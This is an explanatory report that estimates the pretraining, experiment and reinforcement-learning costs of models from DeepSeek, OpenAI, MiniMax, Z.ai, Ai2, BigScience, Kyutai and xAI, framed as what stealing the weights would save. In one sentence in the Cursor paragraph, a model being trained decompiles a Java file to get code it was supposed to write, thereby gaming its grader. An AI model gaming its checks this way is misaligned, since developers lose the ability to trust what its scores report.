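Epoch AI's approximation can be used to estimate what it cost to pretrain DeepSeek's two V4 models. V4-Pro, the larger model, uses 49 billion weights for each token and trained on 33 trillion tokens, which implies about three times as much pretraining computation as V3. If the chips did as much useful work per hour as they did for V3, pretraining took 7.9 million GPU-hours, or about $16 million at $2 an hour. V4-Flash uses 13 billion weights per token and trained on 32 trillion tokens, which comes to about $4 million on the same assumptions. Both figures are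 rough because the approximation ignores V4's new design for handling long texts.

V4-Flash also shows how quickly the replacement cost of an older model can fall. It took about a quarter less pretraining computation than V3 by this estimate, yet its base model outscored V3.2's, an updated V3 of the same size, on most of DeepSeek's tests. A thief who stole V3 today would therefore save less than DeepSeek spent training it, provided the thief could match DeepSeek's current methods.

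The V4 runs went less smoothly than V3's. The training error jumped suddenly, and the jumps recurred even after DeepSeek returned to an earlier snapshot. DeepSeek eventually controlled them with two techniques, one of which slowed training by about 20% while it was active. A thief who had DeepSeek's old recipe but not these fixes might have paid for a failed run or two, which the price of one successful run doesn't include.

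Post-training has also grown since V3. For V4, DeepSeek trained specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then used more than ten of them as teachers for a single final model. The $16 million excludes this work, and V3's 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training would be a poor basis for estimating its cost.

*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists disclosed training costs, including one for MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025. The model's reinforcement learning took three weeks on 512 H800s and cost $530,000, nearly twice the total for R1. The guide labels this as the cost of the reinforcement learning stage, so the figure clearly excludes pretraining, but the entry doesn't mention experiments. Experiments are probably the larger omission, since Epoch AI reports that MiniMax spends much more on them than on final training runs.

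## Experiment spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai

DeepSeek published the cost of V3's final training run but not of the experiments before it, so outsiders had to guess what those cost. Another way to estimate a company's spending on experiments is to take its total computing bill and subtract the cost of the final training runs for the models it released. The rest went to trials, failed runs, synthetic data and unreleased models. Researchers have done this for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, and in each case final runs took less than a quarter of development compute.

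### OpenAI's computing bill for 2024

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on development compute in 2024, and that only about $500 million of it went to final training runs. The total comes from press reports about documents that OpenAI shared with investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving customers and $1 billion for research compute, which was amortized (spread in the accounts) over "multiple years". Epoch AI left out the cost of serving customers and combined the other two items, because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates training from research. OpenAI owned few chips at the time, so these amounts are cloud bills, not hardware purchases.

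Most of the $500 million is for one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster that trained it than about the number of operations involved, so it priced the run directly:

**Cost = chips × days × 24 × price per chip-hour**

| Input | Low (10th percentile) | High (90th percentile) | Geometric midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 | 63,000 |
| Days of training | 90 | 165 | 122 |
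| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 | $2.12 |

The geometric midpoint is the square root of the product of the low and high values. Together the midpoints give 185 million GPU-hours and a cost of about $390 million. The chip count relies partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and the duration on evidence that the run probably lasted from May to September 2024.

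The cost is $130 million with all three inputs at their low values and $1.2 billion with all three at their high values, but neither combination is likely. If the errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a log scale, an 80% range for the cost is $205 million to $750 million. Reporting from inside the project supports a figure in the middle of that range. *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (Seetharaman, 2024) put each of the project's large training runs at about half a billion dollars.

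For the other models, Epoch AI estimated the number of operations and converted it to money. It estimated that GPT-4o's run took between 1 and 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and its range for the video model Sora Turbo spans a factor of 100. It assumed that the reasoning models, such as o1 and o3, took 1% to 30% as much computing as the models they started from. If the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed, the midpoints of these ranges add up to roughly $80 million, over half of it for GPT-4o. Aigazine gives Epoch AI's rounded figure for GPT-4.5 as $400 million. That brings the total to $480 million, or 9.6% of the $5 billion, so the development multiple is about 10.

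The $5 billion is uncertain, partly because the investor documents date from September 2024, so the last quarter in them is a projection. The research item also depends on Epoch AI's guess that OpenAI was spreading the cost over two years, which turns a $1 billion charge into $2 billion of actual spending. A four-year schedule would make that spending $4 billion, raising development compute to $7 billion and the multiple to about 15. If OpenAI spent only the $1 billion, the multiple would be about 8.

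OpenAI's audited accounts, which leaked in 2026, show research and development expenses of $7.81 billion for 2024, according to the blogger Zitron in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. The Financial Times verified the documents. That sum has to cover researchers' pay and data as well as computing. A four-year schedule would leave only $0.8 billion for pay and data. OpenAI's salaries came to $700 million that year, excluding shares, according to a press report cited in *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026). Some of those salaries went to people outside research, but $0.8 billion still looks too small, unless the audited accounts also spread research computing over several years. Epoch AI's figure of $5 billion for computing would leave a more plausible $2.8 billion.

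The dates also affect what counts as an experiment. Epoch AI matched spending in 2024 to models that OpenAI released or announced by the end of March 2025. If OpenAI finished a final training run in 2024 but had not released or announced the model by then, the run counts towards the other $4.5 billion.

### What the 2025 accounts add

OpenAI's research and development expenses rose to $19.18 billion in 2025, out of total costs that Fortune (2026) put at $34 billion. According to Zitron, $10.59 billion of this research and development spending went to Microsoft, most likely, he thinks, for training models. Sevilla and colleagues, who wrote before the leak, had estimated $8.3 billion for research computing and $15 billion for all research and development. Both estimates are a little over a fifth below the leaked figures, although the comparison for computing is inexact because Microsoft may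 not have been OpenAI's only supplier.

Neither the accounts nor the reported figures for Anthropic separate final runs from experiments. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, according to Epoch AI. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) still referred to the 2024 breakdown when it described how OpenAI divides its research computing.

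Final runs would have had to cost about $1 billion in 2025, twice as much as in 2024, to keep their 9.6% share of the new $10.59 billion total. GPT-5's final run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, as Epoch AI argued in 2025, so the extra money would have had to go to other models. GPT-5.2 is one candidate, because it came out in December 2025 with a later knowledge cutoff and possibly a new base model. On this evidence, the multiple for 2025 was probably at least 10, but nobody outside OpenAI can confirm it.

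Some of the money now goes to coding agents that write and run code for researchers, a kind of work that barely existed in 2024. The agents' computing is a development cost, though it isn't a training run. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of these agents, valued at list prices, was recently doubling about every month. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. If it splits that evenly between development and customers, as it roughly did in 2025, it will spend about $25 billion on development compute.

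### Two companies that had to open their books

MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on research computing. They had also released most of their models, which made it possible to estimate the cost of their final training runs separately. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares that estimate with the disclosed spending.

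They assumed that a company pays for a model's development about one quarter before releasing it. For MiniMax, they set spending from October 2024 to September 2025 against models released during 2025. For Z.ai, spending from July 2024 to June 2025 corresponds to models released between October 2024 and September 2025. They then priced each final run from its number of operations:

**Cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour**

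Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. Denain and Wu used the H800's peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a utilization of 15% to 35% for pretraining and training on examples, and a price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. At the geometric midpoints of these ranges, 10²⁴ operations take 1.2 million GPU-hours and cost $2.6 million.

To account for uncertainty in the inputs, the two researchers ran the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn values. Each time, they applied one price and one utilization to every model, reasoning that both depend mostly on the market and the period. This widens the range of results, because a higher price raises the cost of every model, so errors in one model's estimate don't cancel errors in another's.

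| Company | Development compute | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs | Development multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | about 10 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | about 4 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | about 8 |

Even the lowest of these multiples is at the top of the 1.2 to 4 range that Cottier and colleagues assumed for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. The companies differ greatly in size and what they sell, so OpenAI's result is less likely to be an oddity.

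MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one product, a video generator called Hailuo 02. MiniMax didn't publish enough to determine how much computing it used, and Denain and Wu's 90% range for the cost runs from $5 million to $51 million, with a median of $18 million. They considered this reasonable because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue in 2025. When they removed the Hailuo models from the final runs, the share fell from 22.6% to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%, and the multiple rose to about 8. This test removes Hailuo's training runs but keeps its experiments in the total, so a language-only share would be somewhat above 12.2%.

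The estimate is also uncertain for reinforcement learning, which keeps chips less busy than pretraining does because the model spends much of the time generating answers. The article's main text gives a utilization of 5% to 20%, while its appendix gives 1% to 10%. At the geometric midpoints, the same number of operations costs about three times as much under the appendix's range, which could noticeably change the estimate for a model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning.

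There is more serious doubt about the totals. Epoch AI's own breakdown of company spending, which cites pages of the two prospectuses, lists $142 million of research computing for MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025. Denain and Wu give $141 million for those nine months and the last quarter of 2024 combined. For Z.ai, the breakdown lists $183 million for the first half of 2025. Denain and Wu's total for that half and the second half of 2024 is $216 million, which would leave only $33 million for the second half of 2024.

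Z.ai's later accounts show that the higher figure, $183 million for computing, is possible. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) lists research and development expenses of 1.59 billion yuan for the first half of 2025, or about $221 million at the exchange rate Denain and Wu used.

If MiniMax spent at the same rate in the missing quarter, its total was about $190 million and its multiple was 6 instead of 4. If Z.ai spent as much in late 2024 as in early 2025, its total was $366 million and its multiple was nearly 14. Both companies were growing, so these corrections are probably too large, but the published multiples are likely too low. Z.ai's total is also incomplete because it covers fees to outside suppliers but not hardware that the company owned. MiniMax's total doesn't have this gap because the company has no training clusters of its own, according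 to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*.

These shares all measure spending rather than computation. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because researchers wait between jobs, fix bugs and restart jobs that crashed. If OpenAI's experiments did half as much computation per dollar as its final runs, the final runs would account for 17.5% of the computation but 9.6% of the spending. Spending is the better measure for estimating a thief's saving, because a thief who repeated the experiments would have to pay for the idle hours too.

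### Orion, Arrakis and Behemoth

No company has published a breakdown of the rest of its spending. Denain and Wu say it went mainly to trials at various scales, synthetic data generation, and models that the company never releases. Outsiders can't see most of the trials, but the press has reported a few large failures.

GPT-4.5 began as a project called Orion, which OpenAI first meant to be GPT-5, two former employees told Fortune (2025). Microsoft expected to see the new model around the middle of 2024, according to Seetharaman's article, as quoted by Slashdot. OpenAI did at least two large training runs, each lasting months, and the results of both fell short. Earlier press reports had described the model as better than GPT-4 at some language tasks but not much better at programming or mathematics.

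Two such runs, at half a billion dollars each, cost about $1 billion. Epoch AI counts about $400 million for the run that led to the released model. If that was one of the two runs, the other failed and cost about as much, or roughly a tenth of OpenAI's development compute for 2024. The reports don't make clear which runs, if any, contributed to GPT-4.5.

Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth got further before Meta shelved it. Nusca (2025) reports in *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* that Meta released smaller Llama 4 models in April 2025 but delayed the flagship to June, and then to the autumn or later, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. By July, Meta had finished training the model and was holding it back because of poor internal results, according to a New York Times report summarised by Analytics India Magazine. The teams working on it stopped testing after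 Meta set up a new laboratory. According to BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*, a Meta spokesperson replied that the company hadn't released everything it had developed in the past either.

Meta hasn't given a price for Behemoth. Epoch AI thinks it took more than three times as much computing as GPT-4. That much computing would cost over $230 million at the rental rate for GPT-4's run and perhaps half that at 2025 prices. SemiAnalysis called the model an "epic fail", but some of its cost belongs to two smaller models that anyone can download, Scout and Maverick. Meta designed Behemoth partly as a teacher for them, according to Okoone's *Meta delays the launch of llama 4 behemoth*.

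An earlier OpenAI project, Arrakis, was meant to make ChatGPT cheaper to run. Victor and Holmes reported in *OpenAI Dropped Work on New 'Arrakis' AI Model in Rare Setback* that engineers began work on it in late 2022 and that the company dropped the launch by the middle of 2023. Fortune (2023) adds that the model was less efficient than OpenAI had hoped. Neither article gives the project's cost.

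Whether a thief saves the cost of failures like these depends on whether the thief would have failed too. A simple way to price the risk is:

**Expected cost of a working model = cost of one run ÷ chance that a run works**

If each $390 million training run has an even chance of success, a working model costs $780 million on average. The formula assumes the same chance of success on every attempt, but a developer learns from a failed run and should do better the next time. A thief who copies the finished weights avoids the risk of a failed run. This part of the saving is largest for the most ambitious models, because nobody yet knows whether their designs will work.

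### Experiments that serve more than one model

The $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent on everything except final runs is a joint cost. Much of it went toward later models, and GPT-4.5 also relied on experiments from earlier years. Dividing it among the released models in proportion to the cost of their final runs would assign five sixths, about $3.75 billion, to GPT-4.5. A thief would probably need to spend far less to get the same model.

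The problem is worse when a company is growing fast. OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled during 2024, according to Epoch AI's chip-user estimates. If the ideas behind GPT-4.5 came partly from experiments in 2023, those experiments ran on far fewer chips and must have cost much less. Dividing a year's development compute by the compute used for that year's final training runs overstates what went into the finished models, because it counts preparation for larger future models.

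Sevilla and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with GPT-5. They saw no clean way to assign it a share of OpenAI's research spending, so they counted everything OpenAI spent on research and development in the roughly four months between the releases of o3 and GPT-5. The total was around $5 billion, including pay and data. If computing made up the same proportion as in their estimate for the whole year, it accounted for nearly $3 billion. They note that the total could be too low, since earlier reasoning models such as o1 probably helped, or too high, since some of the work will help GPT-6.

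### Whether followers need fewer experiments

A company behind the frontier can learn a good deal from the leaders without stealing anything. Denain and Wu list several ways this happens. Ideas spread through papers and rumours, and rivals can study a model's behaviour to work out how its developer built it. Rivals can also train on a leading model's answers, which is known as distillation. Even knowing that something works helps a follower decide where to look.

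Experiments that a follower can skip are not part of its replacement cost, so they don't count toward what a thief saves. If public knowledge had already made nine tenths of OpenAI's experiments unnecessary, a thief would need to repeat only the remaining tenth without the weights, and stealing them would save the cost of that tenth.

Denain and Wu reason that if followers skip experiments, final training runs should take a larger share of their computing budgets than of the leader's. MiniMax fits this prediction, with a share of 22.6% against OpenAI's 9.6%. Anthropic has also accused MiniMax of a distillation campaign that collected more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models, which would have given MiniMax a shortcut. Z.ai fits less well, because its share of 12.3% is close to OpenAI's even though it had as much to learn from others as MiniMax did. Z.ai's GLM-5 model often identifies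 itself as Claude, but Denain and Wu give this little weight because the model could have learned to do so from AI-written text on the web.

There are only three companies, and the uncertainty in each figure is as large as the differences between the companies. MiniMax's lead over Z.ai disappears when the Hailuo models are excluded, and the disputed spending totals could lower both companies' shares. A company that sells video may also need different experiments from one that installs language models for corporate clients, whatever it learns from the frontier. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

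Even with thirty companies, an unchanged share of spending on final runs wouldn't show that followers have to repeat the leader's research. Suppose a leader spends 90 units on experiments and 10 on a final run. A follower copies what works, so it spends only 27 units on experiments. It has also learned cheaper training methods, so its final run costs 3. Final runs take 10% of both budgets, but the follower has avoided 70% of the experiments. Comparing what two companies spent to reach the same level of performance would be more informative.

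The amounts of money differ much more than the shares do. Excluding final training runs, MiniMax spent about $109 million on development compute and Z.ai about $189 million, compared with OpenAI's $4.5 billion. The gap is partly because the Chinese companies were building less capable models. But their spending covers only what they still had to work out after learning what they could from others, so it is a better guide to a follower's replacement cost than OpenAI's spending. A thief in MiniMax's position who stole a model like MiniMax's own would save at most about $110 million on experiments, and less if some of those experiments were for later models.

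Estimating the cost of the experiments behind a frontier model requires more guesswork. For GPT-4.5's $400 million run, OpenAI's multiple of 10 implies $3.6 billion of other computing, while MiniMax's multiple of 4 implies $1.2 billion. OpenAI's figure includes work for later models and dead ends that nobody else would need to explore. MiniMax's applies a ratio from runs costing a few million dollars to one many times larger, and MiniMax's share is the most doubtful. If half of the $3.6 billion was for later models, the two approaches give a range of $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion. That is a reasonable but loose estimate of what a well-funded developer would have spent on experiments with the public knowledge available in 2024 but none of OpenAI's private results.

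A rival already at the frontier would save much less. It has paid for its own experiments and may know nearly everything it needs. If so, stealing GPT-4.5 would spare it little more than the $400 million training run and the risk that the run fails.

These savings also shrink as methods spread. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the best open models small enough for a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. It also reports that better techniques and data cut the cost of developing a model of a given quality to about a third each year. At that pace, experiments that would have cost a follower $1.5 billion in 2024 would cost about $500 million a year later.

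## The published development records of BLOOM and OLMo

The multiples for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai compare a company's total computing bill with an outsider's estimate of its final training runs. Two open developers, BigScience and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), measured both quantities themselves. BigScience released BLOOM in 2022, and Ai2, a non-profit in Seattle, makes the fully open OLMo models. Both groups were studying environmental impact, so their figures are partly in kilowatt-hours and tonnes of carbon dioxide, which need some care when used as a proxy for cost.

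### BLOOM's electricity

*Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) adds up the electricity used by everything BigScience ran on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. The final run took 118 days on an average of 384 Nvidia A100 chips.

| Use | Electricity (MWh) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final run, 176 billion weights | 433 | 37% |
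| Trial model, 104 billion weights | 267 | 23% |
| Smaller and other models | 362 | 31% |
| Evaluation | 43 | 4% |
| Data processing, benchmarking and similar work | 58 | 5% |
| Total | 1,163 | 100% |

BLOOM's final run made up 37% of the total, a share that the model's own paper, *BLOOM* (2022), also reports. Dividing the total by the final run gives the development multiple of 2.7 that Cottier and colleagues drew on for GPT-4.

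Nobody metered this electricity directly, so Luccioni and her co-authors estimated it by multiplying GPU-hours by rated power, since they saw that the chips were running close to full load. For the final run, 1,082,990 GPU-hours at 400 watts comes to 433,196 kilowatt-hours. The energy figures are therefore chip-hours weighted by each chip type's rated power.

The weighting of GPU-hours matters because BigScience used two types of GPU. The final run took most of the 1.24 million A100 hours, while the experiments ran mostly on older V100s, which account for another 2.2 million hours. A V100 has about 75% of an A100's rated power but only about 40% of its peak speed. The whole project used 3.2 times as many GPU-hours as the final run and 2.7 times as much energy, but only about 2.0 times as much compute if each V100 hour counts as 0.4 of an A100 hour. Rental prices roughly follow performance,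 so the project probably cost closer to 2 times as much as the final run than 3.

It is also unclear which models count as experiments and which as products. BigScience released some of its smaller models, including one with about a billion weights. Models of that size used 159 MWh, and counting all of that energy as part of the final runs would lower the energy multiple from 2.7 to 2.0.

BLOOM dates from before developers spent heavily on midtraining and reinforcement learning. Its record is useful as history, but a project in 2026 has many more stages to experiment with.

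### OLMo's first 813 experiments

Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, measured Ai2's work on models with up to 13 billion active weights. They logged the power draw of one server's GPUs several times a second during each run, then scaled up to all the servers. Before the final runs, Ai2 had done 813 development runs to test starting weights, training settings, midtraining recipes and data mixtures. These took 680,000 GPU-hours and 459 MWh, compared with 913 MWh for the final runs:

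**Development multiple = (459 + 913) ÷ 913 = 1.5**

Experiments used a third of the total energy, though most used very little compared with the runs they informed. The 375 experiments on models with 7 billion weights averaged about half a megawatt-hour each, while the final run for OLMo 2 7B used 157 megawatt-hours.

The multiple of 1.5 is somewhat too low, because the "final" runs include six models that Ai2 trained for internal experiments and never released. Counting those as development raises the multiple to 1.7. The multiple is also 1.7 when measured in GPU-hours, of which Ai2 used 1.65 million in total. That total probably leaves out early models trained on other organisations' machines.

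Carbon emissions would be a poor substitute for energy use here. Ai2 trained one of its first 7-billion-weight models on a hydroelectric supercomputer, so the 149 MWh used in training are recorded as zero emissions. Training a nearly identical model used 114 MWh and emitted 70 tonnes. Emissions are a reasonable measure of computing only if all of the electricity has the same carbon intensity, as it did for BLOOM.

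### Olmo 3 by the day

*Olmo 3* gives a price for the larger of its two model sizes, which has 32 billion weights. Ai2 dedicated a cluster of 1,024 H100s to the project, and about 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the first reasoning model. At $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $2.75 million, or about $49,000 a day. The cost given below for each stage is based on that daily rate.

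| Stage | Days | Chips in use | Cost of the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 44.5 | 512 for 9.5 days, then 1,024 | $2.187 million |
| Midtraining | 1.5 | two runs of 512 | $0.074 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 1 | 1,024 | $0.049 million |
| Training on examples | 2 | four runs of 256 | $0.098 million |
| Preference training | about 2 | 64 per run | $0.098 million |
| Reinforcement learning | 5 | not given | $0.246 million |
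| Total | 56 | | $2.752 million |

Preference training teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers. Subtracting the other two stages from the nine days of post-training leaves two days for it.

Because this estimate counts the cost of the whole cluster for the full elapsed time, it includes crashes, evaluations and about $230,000 for the half of the cluster not needed in the first 9.5 days. It also includes a little experimentation, since the four runs on examples tested different learning rates. After the first release, Ai2 continued the best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to make Olmo 3.1 Think, which would add about $226,000.

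The main omission is research. Ai2 worked out the recipe on models with 7 billion weights or fewer and then quickly applied it to the larger one, so 56 days is the time taken by a team that already knew what to do.

### What the recipe cost

In May 2026, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reported the missing figures, which are the GPU-hours for the whole Olmo 3 project. The figures cover both model sizes, each in a reasoning version and a version that answers directly.

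| Stage | GPU-hours, final runs | GPU-hours, all runs | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,284,762 | 4,074,452 | 3.2 |
| Midtraining and data mixing | 62,183 | 2,481,054 | 40 |
| Training on examples | 21,293 | 299,635 | 14 |
| Preference training | 1,947 | 67,269 | 35 |
| Reinforcement learning | 115,142 | 1,412,630 | 12 |
| Total | 1,485,329 | 8,335,040 | 5.6 |

At the same $2 an hour, the final runs cost $3.0 million and everything else cost $13.7 million. Preference training has a multiple of 35, but its experiments cost only about $130,000. Pretraining experiments cost the most, at $5.6 million, even though pretraining has the lowest multiple.

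Ai2 used another 4.87 million GPU-hours on Frontier, a US government supercomputer, mainly to generate synthetic training data. The paper reports these hours separately because Frontier's AMD chips do much less per hour than H100s. Synthetic data is part of development compute, so the multiple should include it. The paper's carbon figures are a better basis for the multiple than GPU-hours, because they use one carbon intensity throughout and are therefore proportional to electricity use. Measured by carbon, the multiple is 5.3 without the synthetic data and 6.3 with it. Adding the raw GPU-hours instead would overstate it at 8.9.

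Electricity use is also an imperfect measure of what reinforcement learning costs, because the chips that update the weights sit idle about 75% of the time while other chips generate the model's answers. For the large reasoning model, the chips that update the weights accounted for 29% of the reinforcement learning GPU-hours but only 12% of the electricity. Anyone renting them would have paid the full rate, so GPU-hours are the better guide to cost when the chips are all of one type.

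Morrison and colleagues report that development grew from about 50% of total compute in the earlier record to 82% for Olmo 3. But in the earlier tables, development used half as much energy as final training, or a third of the total. The increase was therefore larger than they state, with the total rising from 1.5 times final training to more than 5 times.

Ai2 has published the recipe, data and code, so a developer with enough chips could repeat the final runs for $3.0 million. Had Ai2 kept these secret, an outsider would have needed to run experiments too. The $13.7 million is a rough upper limit on the cost of those experiments, because some of Ai2's must have been dead ends that another team might have avoided. Stealing the weights would therefore have saved that outsider up to five or six times as much as it would save someone with the recipe.

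### Costs outside the records

None of these records gives the cost of staff. BLOOM's energy figures don't account for the time of the more than a thousand researchers who took part in BigScience. Most of the work of collecting data is also missing. BLOOM's figures include the electricity for processing text but not the work of finding it in 46 natural languages, and the Olmo 3 figures don't list the computing used to convert millions of academic PDFs into plain text.

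Leaving out earlier models has a fairly small effect on the multiple. Olmo 3 kept most of OLMo 2's design and settings, and its developers used 25 small OLMo 2 models to decide which tests were informative. Counting all 1.65 million GPU-hours in the 2025 record as preparation for Olmo 3 would raise the multiple from 5.6 to 6.7. That is an overestimate, since much of that time went into finished models that people could use.

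The records also include some work that a thief who had to build the model wouldn't have paid for. The clearest example is Moshi, a model that holds spoken conversations. Its developer, the French non-profit laboratory Kyutai, gave outside researchers its logs. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11% of Moshi's computing went to safety analyses and ablations, which are repeat runs with one component changed to show how much it contributes. Kyutai did most of this work after finishing the final model, to support the published paper. A developer who only wanted a working model could have skipped the ablations.

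### Why the multiples differ

BLOOM and the early OLMo models have lower multiples than any of the three companies, but this isn't true of openly developed models in general. Olmo 3's multiple is 5.6, between MiniMax's 4 and Z.ai's 8. Moshi's final runs used less than 4% of a total of about 3 million GPU-hours, a multiple of more than 25.

Part of the difference comes from narrow accounting in the 2025 record, which concentrated on pretraining, with some midtraining. Restricting Olmo 3 to those two stages lowers its multiple from 5.6 to 4.9, which is still about three times the earlier figure. Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the number of stages in a modern project, each with its own settings to test. By their own count, though, pretraining, midtraining and data mixing used four fifths of all the GPU-hours, which suggests that post-training contributed fairly little to the rise.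 Ai2 ran far more experiments in the early stages than it had before.

Reusing published recipes should also lower the multiple. Moshi is the best test of this because one team built several components and logged them all the same way. Its text model followed well-known methods and had a multiple of 6.5, while the main speech model, which had little to copy from, had one of around 40. Kyutai then adapted the speech model to generate training conversations. The later training stages for this variant had multiples of 9 to 12, compared with 50 to 110 for the same stages of the original. López-Rauhut and colleagues conclude that novel work takes more resources. However, the component that converts sound into tokens also had a multiple of about 110, even though they class it as fairly standard.

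Even a familiar recipe leaves plenty to test. Olmo 3's pretraining had a multiple of 3.2 although it closely followed OLMo 2.

The effect of the research programme's size is harder to separate from other factors. Between the two OLMo records, GPU-hours grew tenfold for experiments and by about half for final runs, so the larger programme had the higher multiple. This pattern does not hold across organisations. Olmo 3's computing cost about $17 million at rental prices, an eighth of what MiniMax reported for development compute, but Olmo 3 had the higher multiple. Moshi used less than half as many GPU-hours as Olmo 3 and had the highest multiple.

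The counts also differ in scope. The company figures that Denain and Wu used cover all research in a given period, while the OLMo and BLOOM figures cover named projects. Morrison and colleagues treat the similarity between Olmo 3's 82% and the companies' 77% to 90% as corroboration, but Ai2's percentage might be higher if it included all of the institute's research, and OpenAI's might be lower if it covered only GPT-4.5. López-Rauhut and colleagues think this problem affects established laboratories most, because a new project there can draw on earlier work that its log doesn't include. Kyutai built Moshi soon after its founding and had fewer earlier projects to draw on, which may also help explain its high multiple.

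## Grok 4 and the growing share of reinforcement learning

Post-training took 9% of the GPU-hours in Olmo 3's final runs and 21% of the hours for the whole project, and most of that was reinforcement learning. The stage grew much larger at xAI, which ran reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale", according to *Grok 4* (2025), its announcement of the model released that July.

This matters for theft because a developer has more than one set of weights worth stealing: the base model, from before post-training, and the finished model, from after it. If post-training is a small job, a capable thief gains nearly as much from the base model as from the finished one, and an honest developer can avoid most of the work by downloading a free base model. Neither is true when post-training makes up half the cost of training.

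### Why the attempts are expensive

Pretraining uses text that already exists, and every token in it gives the model a correct answer to learn from, whereas in reinforcement learning the model has to write its own training material. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-weight model mainly on mathematics problems in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. At each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 512 problems, and an attempt could run to 16,384 tokens. That is 8,192 attempts and up to 134 million tokens per step. Over the 200 steps of this small academic run, the model could have written up to 27 billion tokens.

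The model needs several attempts at each task because the usual method works by comparison. For each attempt, the training program calculates:

**Adjustment = score of this attempt − average score of all attempts at the task**

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25. Each correct attempt gets +0.75, which makes its tokens more likely, and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every adjustment is zero and the model learns nothing. Some versions also divide the adjustment by the spread of the scores.

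Developers therefore need tasks that the model can solve some of the time, and harder ones as it improves. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes this problem in training a programming model. The model began to solve most of its training problems, so Cursor selected and created harder ones during the run, and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for the previous version. In one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program and the model has to rebuild it. The program's tests serve as the grader.

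Attempts at such tasks can span hundreds of thousands of tokens. It is hard to tell from a single final score which of several hundred steps went wrong, so Cursor added written hints at the point of a mistake. Graders also need supervision. In one case, the model decompiled a Java file to reconstruct code it was supposed to write itself.

Programs can check mathematics and run tests, but they can't grade answers to most ordinary requests. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) explains that DeepSeek used another model to score those answers against criteria specific to each request. Running that model takes more computing. The paper also describes more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts that DeepSeek generated for training with tools. Developers' payments for tasks and graders are a data cost, separate from the cost of computing.

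### The price of an operation

Reinforcement learning takes more chip time per operation than pretraining because the model has to write its answers one token at a time, while it can process all the tokens of a training passage at once. Denain and Wu assumed that chips run at 15% to 35% of peak speed in pretraining, and in reinforcement learning at 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. The table applies their cost formula at the geometric midpoint of each range, at $2.12 per GPU-hour.

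| Work | Share of peak speed | GPU-hours for 10²⁴ operations | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 23% | 1.2 million | $2.6 million |
| Reinforcement learning, main text | 10% | 2.8 million | $6.0 million |
| Reinforcement learning, appendix | 3% | 8.9 million | $19 million |

An operation in reinforcement learning costs 2.3 times as much as one in pretraining under the main text's assumption, and about 7 times as much under the appendix's. A reinforcement learning stage with 10% of a run's operations would therefore take 20% of the spending under the first assumption and 45% under the second. A claim that reinforcement learning has reached some share of "compute" is ambiguous unless the developer says whether it counted operations or chip time.

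Better software can narrow the difference. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of dividing the work between chips that generate answers and chips that update the weights. In the first, the generating chips finished a large batch before the updates began. In the second, they generated answers continuously and received new weights as soon as these were ready, even in the middle of an answer. Both methods reached about the same final score, but the continuous one needed much less computing because the chips spent less time idle.

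### Grok 4's bill

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100s and cost $490 million. Epoch based the estimate on what was known about Grok 3 and on assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up training. Those assumptions came mostly from xAI statements that Epoch considers vague.

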